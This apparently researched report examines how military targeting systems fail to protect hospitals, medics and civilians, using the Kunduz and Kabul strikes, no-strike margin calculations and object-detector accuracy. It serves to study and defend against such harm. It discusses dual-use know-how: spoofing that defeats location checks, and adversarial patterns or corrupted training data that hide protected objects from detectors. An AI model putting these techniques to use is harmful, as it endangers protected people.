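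On the night of 2 October, an Afghan unit set out to retake a compound of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. An AC-130U, a gunship that circles its target and fires from its side, flew in support. It took off 69 minutes early because troops were under fire, so the crew missed their briefing. They had no chart of no-strike sites, and the aircraft's guidance system had no data on the ones in Kunduz. A headquarters e-mailed them a file showing the hospital, but the aircraft's data link failed before they received it. Nobody at the headquarters checked that the file had arrived or radioed the location to the crew.

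The pilot then moved to another orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, and the sensors located points less accurately from there. An American air controller on the ground radioed the correct coordinates of the NDS compound. When the crew entered them, the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of the compound. The operators looked nearby for something more like a target and found the hospital, a large complex about 300 metres from the field. They asked the controller whether this was the right place, and he said yes after 15 seconds. Neither he nor his commander could see the hospital or the NDS compound, and he didn't tell the crew that.

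The crew had a good chance to correct the mistake when the aircraft moved directly over the city. The camera operator entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, the NDS compound that was the intended target. He asked for certainty before anyone declared the people below hostile. But the navigator told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field, and asked for a better description. Through an interpreter, the Afghan unit described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The crew could see a vehicle gate only on the south side of the NDS compound, while the hospital had a covered gate on its north side, so they chose the hospital.

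General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said the crew "remained fixated on the physical description" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. Haste is a weaker explanation, because the crew watched the hospital and the people around it for 68 minutes before firing, and the investigators concluded that the target was not time-sensitive.

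### The check at headquarters

At 2.07 a.m., less than a minute before the aircraft opened fire, a crew member radioed the hospital's coordinates to the operations centre at Bagram air base. He used the wrong radio procedure. Nobody at Bagram acknowledged the message, read the coordinates back or plotted them on a map. Even if staff there had responded promptly, they would have had only seconds to compare the coordinates with the list by hand.

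Staff at the special operations headquarters were also confused about the target. They believed the Afghan unit was heading for an NDS prison in the south of the city, and they had a drone watching the prison.

MSF's representative in Kabul telephoned at 2.19 to say that the hospital was under attack. Headquarters asked the gunship's crew for their coordinates and whether there had been any damage to the trauma centre "to the south". Headquarters staff knew where the hospital was but still thought the gunship was firing at something else. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan gives both 2.25 and 2.33, in different passages, as the time when headquarters understood that the gunship was firing at the hospital. The firing stopped at 2.38, after 211 rounds. The investigators' figure of 30 minutes for the attack is probably more reliable than the hour or so that MSF's staff remembered, because the investigators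 had the aircraft's recordings.

The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) later put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* mentions the higher toll but says nobody has independently verified it.

### The keep-out margin

An automatic location check measures the shortest distance from the aimpoint to the outline of each listed site. It blocks the attack if that distance is no greater than a margin that allows for errors in both positions:

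*d* ≤ *k* × √(*m*² + *n*²)

Here *d* is the measured distance, *m* is the typical error in the site's mapped position, *n* is the typical navigation error in the aimpoint's position, and *k* is a number designers choose according to how cautious they want to be.

Suppose the map error is 10 metres and the navigation error is 15 metres. If the two are unrelated, they will sometimes partly cancel out, so the combined error is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 metres, rather than 25. With *k* set at three, the margin is 54 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 18 metres in any one direction, the check would miss an aimpoint on the hospital's outer wall about once in 740 attacks, because the aimpoint would appear to lie more than 54 metres outside the wall. With *k* set at two, the margin would shrink to 36 metres and the check would miss about one such attack in 44.

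The formula works only if the database holds the site's outline. Suppose it holds just the centre point of a building 120 metres long. The ends lie 60 metres from that point, outside the 54-metre margin, so the check would allow an attack on either end of the building. With an outline, the measured distance would be zero and the check would block the attack.

Widening the circle around the centre point would cover the ends, but it would also put neighbouring land off limits, as with a large hospital compound.

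Ten weeks after the Kunduz hospital strike, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the intelligence agencies that support commands to supply outlines of protected sites. Aid groups often know the coordinates of only one or two points at a site. At Kunduz, MSF sent one position for the main building, which its staff had taken directly in front of it, and another for the office about 38 metres away.

The margin is meant to stop an attacker from mistaking a listed site for something else and hitting it. It doesn't account for blast, fragments or a weapon that misses. A bomb aimed 60 metres from a ward would pass this check and could still kill patients, so staff need a separate damage estimate.

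### What a check would have caught at Kunduz

A location check would have stopped the attack only if it had used the coordinates of the place the guns were aimed at. The investigators' bearings and distances put the NDS compound about 440 metres from the hospital, and Central Command rounds this to 400. The table applies the 54-metre margin to each position someone could have checked that night.

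| Position checked | Distance from the hospital | Would the check block the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates that the ground force sent | About 440 m | No |
| The field where the camera first pointed | About 300 m | No |
| The hospital, as located from the distant orbit | Perhaps 330 m | Probably not |
| The hospital, as located from overhead | Close to zero | Yes |

The third row is an estimate. From the distant orbit, the camera pointed 329 metres away from the coordinates the crew had entered. If the system made an equal error when calculating coordinates from the camera's view, it would have placed the hospital about 330 metres from its entry on the list. A single check at that stage might therefore have wrongly reassured the crew. The coordinates they later sent to headquarters did match the hospital, so a check just before firing would have caught the mistake.

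The Guardian's *Kunduz hospital attack* (2015) quotes the American military as saying that the lack of a single system for vetting proposed targets against the no-strike list contributed to the attack but did not cause it. This is fair, because such a system would have vetted the NDS compound, not the hospital, and found no conflict. But a plan with no-strike sites marked on it might have made the ground commander ask which compound the crew were watching. The American procedure for approving plans did not require anyone to consult the list, and the planners of the Kunduz operations did not.

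Software could also compare the position in the order with the position of the aimpoint. At Kunduz these were about 440 metres apart, far more than the navigation error from overhead could explain. Because this comparison doesn't need a no-strike list, it would have protected MSF's three other sites in Kunduz, which were not added to the list until 23 October, nearly three weeks after the attack. It would not have helped at Minab, where the two positions matched but were both wrong. It is also weaker for an autonomous weapon that searches by target profile, because without a target position the software can only confirm that the object is inside the search area.

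If the crew had found the intended compound, neither comparison would have prevented an unlawful attack on it and whoever was inside. The investigators found that the ground commander had no authority to order the strike and that nobody had seen a hostile act at either compound. The Afghan convoy he said he was defending was about 9 kilometres from its objective.

Crootof cites a finding that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Checking a target's location against the list can prevent only those cases in which the victims were at a listed place.

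According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the U.S. military responded by loading the no-strike database into aircraft systems before take-off, so that crews depend less on messages after launch. This deals with the failed data link, but the release doesn't mention an automatic alarm. A crew as sure of its target as this one might not have thought to check the list.

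### Wrong and duplicate coordinates

The check depends on accurate coordinates, which are easy to copy wrongly. MSF gave the latitude of its main building as 36 degrees, 43 minutes and 4.91 seconds. If a clerk had typed this as 36 degrees and 43.491 minutes, the entry would have moved about 760 metres north. No reasonable margin would cover such a mistake, so the entry would protect whatever stood at the wrong spot instead of MSF's building.

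Shortened map references cause smaller errors. A six-figure military grid reference identifies a square 100 metres across, and software that takes the square's south-west corner as the position may be up to 141 metres off. The record therefore needs to show how precise the original reference was so the software can widen the margin.

Matching by name is even riskier. The database entry for the MSF trauma centre in Kunduz seems to have read "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", which a search for "MSF" or "trauma centre" would not have found. Kunduz also had a provincial hospital, which American planners had listed on 29 September as an objective to secure. Names are more useful as a second check on the coordinates. If the name and the position seem to refer to different buildings, an analyst should look at both.

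When a site has two entries with different coordinates, the safest rule is to protect both positions until someone establishes which is right. This may put an empty lot off limits for a few days, but deleting the entry that looks older could remove the only correct one. If the site is a hospital, the best way to find out is probably to send its staff a satellite image and ask them to mark their buildings. Central Command says the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities in Afghanistan were verified after the attack, but it does not explain how.

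### Jamming and spoofing

Many weapons find their own position from satellite signals, which are so weak by the time they reach the ground that an enemy can jam them by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The weapon then has to rely on inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its acceleration and turning. Small errors in those measurements accumulate, so the position becomes less certain the longer the jamming lasts.

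A fixed margin would soon be too small, because drift increases the error over time. The next table adds a hypothetical drift of half a metre per second to the earlier errors of 10 and 15 metres. The last column shows the share of a city that would lie within the margin of at least one listed site, assuming ten small sites per square kilometre, scattered at random.

| Time since the weapon lost the signal | Combined error | Margin | Share of the city off limits |
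|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 m | 54 m | 9% |
| 1 minute | 35 m | 105 m | 29% |
| 2 minutes | 63 m | 188 m | 67% |
| 5 minutes | 151 m | 453 m | Nearly all |

This lets an enemy disarm a weapon over a city just by jamming it for five minutes, and a commander could reasonably object to that. But a weapon with an error of 151 metres can't distinguish a barracks from the clinic across the road by location alone. A better answer is to reduce the error, which the weapon can do without satellites if its camera can match the roads and buildings below to a stored map. This may not work at night, in smoke or over a badly damaged city.

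Spoofing is a greater threat to the check than jamming. The enemy broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position, yet the receiver may still report an error of only a few metres. The margin then stays at 54 metres when it should be several hundred.

Suppose spoofing shifts a weapon's estimate of its own position 200 metres east. If the weapon calculates a target's coordinates from that estimate, it will place a hospital 200 metres east of the hospital's entry on the list, and the check will allow an attack on the hospital. The check will also block an attack on a lawful target 200 metres west of the hospital. If a weapon instead flies to fixed coordinates, the coordinates may pass the check and the weapon may still land somewhere else.

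Encrypted military signals are harder to counterfeit. Software can also compare the satellite position with the inertial one and with landmarks in the camera's view. If the positions differ by 200 metres, the software should include the 200 metres in the navigation error and widen the margin accordingly, even if the receiver reports no fault.

### Moving targets

A vehicle that is far from any listed site when a weapon is launched may be next to one when the weapon arrives. Suppose a military lorry is 300 metres from a hospital and driving towards it at 15 metres a second, and a missile will take 20 seconds to reach the lorry. A check of the lorry's position at launch would find no listed site within 54 metres, but the lorry will be at the hospital when the missile hits it.

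The software should instead consider everywhere the lorry could be at impact. In 20 seconds it can travel 300 metres, so with the 54-metre margin, the check should flag any listed site within 354 metres. Four seconds before impact, the lorry can travel only another 60 metres, and the distance falls to 114 metres. Road maps can narrow the area further, since a lorry can't drive through buildings, though the driver may turn off at any junction.

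Using only the wide distance at launch would rule out most attacks on vehicles in a city, but relying on the narrow one near impact would leave little time to turn the missile away if the target were beside a hospital. A reasonable compromise is to launch only if the lorry's likely route avoids listed sites, then repeat the check as the lorry moves and divert the missile if the route changes.

A gun fires repeatedly, so the check against the list should continue after the first shot. The Kunduz gunship averaged about one round every nine seconds, and MSF's first call reached headquarters 11 minutes into the attack. If a duty officer had been able to enter that report as a temporary block, and a working link had carried it to the aircraft, the gunship could have stopped firing about 19 minutes earlier.

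A lorry driver who knows about the margin around protected sites may park beside a clinic. The software can then only hold fire and report the reason. The commander must judge whether attacking a lawful target so close to a protected one would be proportionate, which distance alone doesn't determine, and may decide to wait until the lorry leaves.

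## Recognising protected people and objects by sensor

A list of places cannot cover ambulances, medics, aid convoys or the wounded, so a weapon or targeting program has to recognise them through a camera or other sensor. Engineers have demonstrated software that marks red crosses on tents and lorries, but nobody seems to have published how often it misses them in battlefield conditions.

### How an object detector works

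The usual tool is an object detector, a program that finds and names things in an image. To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures and give each box a label, or class, such as "lorry" or "tank". The detector produces its own boxes and labels for the same pictures. Training software measures how far these differ from the human ones, adjusts the detector's internal settings to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. Engineers keep some pictures back to test the finished detector.

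For each object it finds, the detector gives a box around it, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the program drops any detection that scores below it. A low threshold for ambulances means fewer missed ambulances but more lorries mistaken for them. This is usually the right choice when detecting an ambulance vetoes an attack, but the class "tank" in the same weapon needs a high threshold.

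Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics*, part of the manual for a popular family of object detectors, covers how well a detector finds objects and how well it locates them. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If a picture contains 100 ambulances and the detector reports 20 of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% but its miss rate is 80%.

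Developers often average a detector's results over all classes, which can hide a serious failure on one class. A detector with ten classes could score 100% on nine and zero on ambulances, and still average 90%.

### Objects missing from the training data

Many detectors can choose only among the classes their engineers gave them, plus "background" for anything that isn't an object of interest. They compute a raw score *z* for each option and convert the scores into confidences that add up to one:

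*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Suppose a detector has classes only for lorries and tanks, and an ambulance comes into view. The invented scores in the table show what happens when engineers add an ambulance class. In practice, retraining would change the other scores too.

| Class | Raw score | Confidence without an ambulance class | Confidence with one |
|---|---|---|---|
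| Military lorry | 3.0 | 82% | 18% |
| Tank | 0.5 | 7% | 1% |
| Background | 1.0 | 11% | 2% |
| Ambulance | 4.5 | – | 79% |

The 82% means only that the ambulance looks much more like a lorry than like the other options, but a weapon with a threshold of 80% would still attack it.

Other detectors score each class separately, so an ambulance may score below every threshold and go unreported. If the weapon attacks only what it recognises, an unreported ambulance is safe on its own but in danger when parked beside a tank, because the weapon recognises the tank and has no indication that anything next to it is protected.

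Newer models that link pictures with text can search for "an ambulance" from a written description, without a labelled class. This makes it easier to find protected objects that have no class of their own, but somebody still has to tell the model to look for ambulances, and its training data must include pictures that resemble the view from a drone.

A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have been trained to recognise very few kinds of object. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators sent it towards a petrol station without designating a target, and its software most likely selected the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. It missed and hit the wall of an apartment building where people were sheltering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the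 Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) that the onboard computer held "pretrained target categories". Better classification would not necessarily have prevented the deaths, because the drone missed its target, but a detector built only to find propane tanks cannot detect people standing near them.

Decision-support software can also fail to mark protected objects that move. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, describes Maven's map as showing potential targets in yellow, with friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. An ambulance on the road would presumably get a blue outline only if a detector or an analyst recognised it.

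### Red crosses and other markings

In the best-known demonstration of emblem recognition, Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, an openly available detector from the mid-2010s, on video of a mobile military hospital. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions of the image that might contain an object, then assigns a class to each. It drew boxes around the tents and lorries and, inside some of those boxes, smaller ones around red crosses.

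The software can infer from the nested boxes that the cross is on the tent, which allows a veto to protect the whole tent and its patients rather than only the patch of canvas around the cross. Devitt and colleagues suggest that the technique could have saved medical workers in Yemen, but their only evidence for the recognition step is example pictures. They give no count of missed emblems and no results for dirty, damaged or distant ones.

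The later work on Athena AI did not produce public error rates either. The evidence so far shows only that software can recognise a red cross in some pictures. A commander could not use it to estimate how many marked ambulances a weapon would fail to recognise.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in 2026, reports that the Pentagon requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons but does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors. It also reports that the Pentagon has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article argues that protective emblems appear to be missing from military training data, or that models treat them as background, because armed forces collect mostly pictures of fighting and lawful targets. It recommends that the Pentagon add pass/fail tests for emblems and that the ICRC set up a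 working group on training data and standards.

The article's point about missing requirements is stronger than its point about missing data, because the policies are published but the training data are secret. The claim about data is an inference from the kind of pictures armies tend to collect. The article also argues that the gap breaches the duty to take feasible precautions under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified that protocol, so for American forces the argument must rest on customary law.

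A shared set of training pictures would be fairly cheap and would help every country that used it. It would need to include the logos of aid groups, because Just Security points out that many use their own, and a detector trained only on the Geneva emblems would miss them. Some protected people display no emblem or logo. After the Taliban attacked medical vehicles and staff, Danish forces in Afghanistan advised their medics not to show the emblem, according to Chatham House. Those medics were still legally protected, because the law gives them that status and the emblem only helps others recognise it.

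The ICRC distinguishes protective use of the emblem, which marks medical services in a conflict, from indicative use, by which national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies identify themselves. The cross looks much the same in sensor data in both cases. This hardly matters when detecting the emblem vetoes an attack, because a van belonging to a Red Cross society is very unlikely to be a lawful target. False use of the emblem by an enemy is a harder problem.

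### Surrender, injury and medical work

Devitt and colleagues also published pictures from trials of software that recognises surrender. It marked a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air, apart from a rifle. They suggest tracking changes over time, so that the software detects a person holding a gun, dropping it and raising both hands. Such a sequence is better evidence of surrender than a single pose, but the camera has to capture it from the start. A drone that arrives after the gun is on the ground will record only the end.

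The same pose can mean different things. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) presents a dataset of twelve gestures that firefighters and other rescue workers could use to command robots. Raised hands mean "I need help", and pointing to the head with both hands means "come to me". Two cameras at different heights recorded each gesture, which should help a detector cope with changes of viewpoint. If engineers trained a weapon on these pictures without changing the labels, it might detect raised hands perfectly and still not classify them as surrender. This case is easy to fix, because a weapon should not fire on a person asking for help either.

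Rescue research could also supply data on people who have collapsed. Arteaga, at NASA, describes a dataset in progress on human stance, for drones that would reach an accident before the ambulance. It is based on 30 test flights in early 2024. However, few people at an accident scene are hiding from the drone, while on a battlefield hiding is one of the main difficulties.

A soldier lying still may be wounded, dead, asleep or waiting in ambush. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose to separate these cases with pose estimation, a technique that locates a person's joints in an image and classifies the posture. They would collect drone videos from the internet and military archives, with equal amounts of day and night footage from ordinary and infrared cameras and a balanced range of combatants and non-combatants. People would label the videos,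 and a model trained on them would give at least a yes-or-no answer on whether a person is protected. The weapon could then prompt its operator for a decision or abort by itself.

They built no dataset and tested no model. Labelling would probably be the hardest part, since a person watching a ten-second clip often can't tell a badly wounded soldier from one keeping still to avoid notice. Internet videos are also an unrepresentative sample, because armed groups choose which ones to publish, and footage of a drone that held its fire is less likely to appear than footage of a successful attack.

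Hinck and colleagues also suggest recognising people who are taking part in combat and excluding everyone else from targeting. The advantage is that a person the model can't classify counts as protected. This approach works better for civilians than for the wounded, who may still be wearing a uniform and lying beside a rifle.

Medics pose a similar problem because they may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Reed, in *What Comes After Geneva?*, recalls a discussion at a drone school near Kyiv about how an operator could tell a medic from an armed soldier carrying a stretcher. The medic and the patient are protected, but the soldier is not. No detector could distinguish the medic from the soldier when they appear as small figures on a screen. Designers could make the weapon hold fire whenever it detects a stretcher, since an explosion that kills the bearer will probably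 kill the patient too. This would prevent some lawful attacks, and soldiers might start carrying empty stretchers.

### Published accuracy figures

Most public figures for military recognition software are old, and none measures how well it recognises protected people or objects. The table combines figures from Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, and the Air Force Times.

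| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017–2018 | Early Maven detectors, used in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| 2021 | Experimental US Air Force targeting software | About 25% accurate, while rating its confidence at 90% |
| Reported in 2024 | Maven | About 60% accurate overall and below 30% in poor conditions, against 84% overall for human analysts |
| 2026 | Automatic targeting, as described by a Ukrainian drone maker | Fewer than half of targets found, because most are camouflaged |

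These percentages don't form a trend, because the tests used different images and classes and didn't all measure the same thing. The first percentage is closer to precision, since it concerns the detections Maven made, and the last is closer to recall, since it concerns the targets a drone's software found.

The 2024 figures are still the newest public percentages for Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran the programme's image recognition from 2022, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figure. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, describes dramatic improvement in the platform as a whole but also gives no accuracy rate.

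Image recognition has advanced a great deal since those tests, so current models are probably well above 60%, and the agency's claim is plausible. But matching human performance is a modest standard. If human performance still means 84%, a model that matched it would get about one object in six wrong. An overall figure also doesn't show how accurate a model is in fog, where Maven's accuracy once fell by half or more.

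The Air Force result is the most worrying one for weapon design because designs such as Arkin's ethical governor rely on a certainty threshold. An 80% threshold will not screen out identifications that a detector scores at 90% confidence but gets right only a quarter of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the training data. Engineers can correct inflated scores by comparing them with real results, but the correction holds only in conditions like those of the test.

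People make the same kinds of mistake. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes cases from Afghanistan in which soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they thought it was about to attack. CNA recommends comparing autonomous weapons with other weapons by how often each hits the wrong people. This is the right comparison, but nobody has published the data needed to make it.

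### The Kabul drone strike

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation, according to the ACLU, which represented it. Three days before the strike, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops, and American forces expected another attack.

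A strike cell in Qatar watched Ahmadi from the air for about eight hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the cell's members made a series of assumptions during that time. They mistook the water containers he loaded into his car for explosives. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that an official review later found evidence that children had been at the site two minutes before the launch.

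Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the Pentagon's review of the drone strike and interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. The full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) notes that Said did not share the specific intelligence behind the strike. Outsiders therefore can't check how good the original reasons for following the car were.

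Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his own account raises doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme. CNA's examples support the article's view, since American forces had for years mistaken ordinary activity in Afghanistan for a threat.

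The evidence does not show that an algorithm chose the target. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the possibility that software matched Ahmadi's behaviour to a car-bomb pattern. It draws a parallel with an Israeli missile strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters after the family had loaded water jugs. But it says it is impossible to know how either target was selected. There is also evidence against the idea in the Kabul case, since Kraus, reviewing a history of Project Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that the strike took place without any help from Maven.

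A member of the Maven team went further, claiming that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. This is possible, since a detector might have picked up a child in the courtyard, and two minutes would have been long enough to call off the launch if somebody had acted on the alert. A detector would have helped less with the containers, because a camera shows only the outside of a jug, and a correct label of "container" would have fitted what the strike cell already believed.

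Software that looked for suspicious behaviour could easily make such errors more common. Suppose one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and a pattern of behaviour fits 90% of car bombs and 1% of ordinary cars. Out of a million cars, the software would flag 90 cars with bombs and about 10,000 ordinary cars, so fewer than 1% of the flagged cars would carry a bomb. Even if good intelligence narrowed the search to a group in which one car in 100 carried a bomb, more than half of the flagged cars would be harmless.

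After 2009, the international force in Afghanistan reduced misidentification of civilians partly by studying what normal civilian life looked like in an area before acting there. CNA found that these and other changes cut civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. Engineers could apply the same idea to training data by including many pictures of people loading cars, carrying tools and fetching water.

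### Distance, weather and dirt

Even a well-trained detector needs enough detail in the image. If a drone's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and each picture spans 200 metres of ground, a one-metre cross on an ambulance roof is about ten pixels across, which may be enough. A ten-centimetre cross on a medic's armband fills about one pixel, which is too little to show its shape.

The camera's angle also affects how well it can see the emblem. A camera directly overhead can't see a cross on the ambulance's door. A camera 20 degrees above the horizon can see the door, but the cross on the roof appears squashed to about a third of its length.

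Darkness and dust can hide an emblem completely. Many military aircraft use infrared cameras, which record heat, and Devitt and colleagues warn that a coloured marking may not stand out in an infrared image. A red cross and its white background may be at the same temperature. Adding an ordinary camera helps by day, because it can show the marking beside a warm engine that the infrared camera has detected. At night, the two cameras together may show only the engine.

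In video, the detector examines each frame separately, so it may find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. Manson, who wrote the Maven history, says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Maven's first labels flickered on and off for this reason, and that analysts in Somalia stopped using the labels because they were so distracting. A veto that checked only the last frame before an attack could therefore miss an emblem that the detector had found a moment earlier.

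Combining frames makes the check more reliable. The table assumes that a detector finds an emblem in 60% of frames that contain one, wrongly reports one in 2% of other frames, and makes errors in each frame that are unrelated to its errors in the others.

| The veto blocks the attack if the detector reports an emblem in | Real emblems recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single frame | 60% | 2% |
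| Any of ten frames | More than 99.9% | 18% |
| At least three of ten frames | 99% | About 0.1% |

In practice, errors in successive frames are usually related. If mud covers the cross in the first of ten frames, it will cover it in the other nine, so the extra frames add almost no information. Dirt on the lens has the same effect. When the Pentagon tried Maven's algorithms on small unmanned boats, sea spray on the camera sometimes made the algorithms lose the ship they were tracking. If there is time, moving the drone to another angle would give the detector new information.

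### New theatres and convoys that look military

A detector trained in one place may do badly in another. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. When the Pentagon wanted the software to recognise Chinese warships, it had to collect a huge new set of images. Ambulances vary at least as much as warships. Some are white vans, some are green army lorries, and some are farmers' pickups with a mattress in the back. An armed force can photograph the other side's warships for years before a possible war, but it is much less likely to have photographed the pickups.

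Aid convoys are hard to recognise by sensor even in good weather. Their staff often travel in organised columns and armoured vehicles, use a lot of communications equipment, store supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups about safe passage. Just Security warns that this resembles military activity. A target profile built from vehicle types, movement and radio signals could therefore closely match an aid convoy, and more data of the same kind might only increase the system's confidence in the match.

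Markings are the most obvious way to identify protected people and objects, but they do not always prevent an attack. In April 2024, Israeli forces hit a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza. For a marking to prevent a strike, a detector would have to recognise it under the conditions of the attack, and someone would have to have decided beforehand that recognising it stops the strike.

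### Deliberate interference with the image

An enemy may try to mislead the detector. Researchers have repeatedly shown that certain printed patterns can make a detector miss a car or a person that any human would notice. These patterns generally work less well outdoors than in computer simulations, because distance, light and viewing angle keep changing. Most of this research concerns ordinary vehicles, aircraft and pedestrians. No one seems to have published measurements of how such patterns affect the recognition of ambulances or protective emblems.

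Armies mostly want to hide their own equipment, but an enemy might also want a protected site to go unrecognised, so that the attacker hits it and takes the blame. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* mentions the risk of somebody corrupting training data for this purpose. This is in some ways worse than painting a pattern on one vehicle, because it can affect every weapon that uses a detector trained on that data.

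Devitt and colleagues would forbid developers to start from a model with unverified training data, since such a model may contain weaknesses that survive further training. Following this rule strictly would be expensive, as most developers save time and money by building on existing models. Hinck and colleagues say engineers should harden recognition models against manipulated images. Neither group reports testing how much its proposal would help.

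Engineers usually harden a detector by including disturbed images in its training. This tends to help most against the kinds of disturbance they anticipated, and it can make the detector slightly worse on ordinary images. Suppose hardening raises a detector's miss rate from 5% to 7% for ordinary ambulances and lowers it from 60% to 30% for those whose appearance an enemy has disturbed. The table shows the total missed out of 1,000 ambulances.

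| Share of ambulances disturbed | Missed by the original detector | Missed by the hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 |
| 2% | 61 | 75 |
| 10% | 105 | 93 |

With these invented figures, hardening saves ambulances only if the enemy disturbs more than about 6% of them. A developer who reports only the improvement on disturbed images, from 60% to 30%, would leave out the added errors on undisturbed ones. A second kind of sensor may be a better defence, because a pattern that misleads an ordinary camera will often have no effect on radar or an infrared camera. But neither can read a painted red cross reliably, so the second sensor may confirm that a vehicle is there but not that it is an ambulance.

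## Deciding what to do in doubt

A weapon built to attack army lorries will eventually encounter something that no list covers and that its detector can't identify, such as a pickup with a warm engine and a tarpaulin over the back. It can attack, leave the pickup alone, look again or refer the decision to a person. The law of armed conflict limits these options, but lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack and who has to resolve it.

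### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, contains two presumptions of civilian status. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, counts as civilian when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using it for military ends.

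The second presumption helps only once an object has been recognised as something normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school. A warm shape in an infrared image could be a school bus or a troop carrier, and nobody can say which presumption applies until it has been identified. Designers therefore also have to rely on the attacker's separate duty to check what a target is, which applies to all targets, including unrecognised objects.

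The protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough, and governments have set different standards. The table draws on the standards Sari collects.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol | Even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" gives a target the benefit of the doubt |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
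| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's standard is easy to express as a number, and an engineer programming "reasonable certainty" would have to choose one. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, since the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a wrong identification.

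Where fighters wear no uniform, it is usually hard to tell who is a civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review that defends autonomous weapons, suggests that a cautious program would treat everyone there as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a rifle at troops. Such a program would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone.

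In a harder case from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the other side loses protection for as long as the theft lasts. The two thefts would look the same on camera. The cautious program would spare both thieves, and sparing the second is the kind of error the presumption is meant to favour.

### The duty to verify

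Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and that no other rule protects them. The same duty exists in customary law, so it also binds countries that never ratified the protocol, including the United States.

The duty is to do everything feasible to identify targets correctly, and the governments that negotiated the protocol rejected an absolute obligation to identify every target correctly. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and a commander may take into account a shortage of surveillance aircraft or the risk to troops who would have to gather more information.

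According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian military manuals require attackers to keep reassessing a target until they attack it, even when it is on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out.

Sari divides verification into four elements and shows how people and machines might share them in two weapons. One is the radar-hunting Harpy. The other is a more ambitious, hypothetical design based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. An operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 a target before release, but Sari's version would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

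| Element | Question it answers | Harpy | Camera-guided weapon that searches |
|---|---|---|---|
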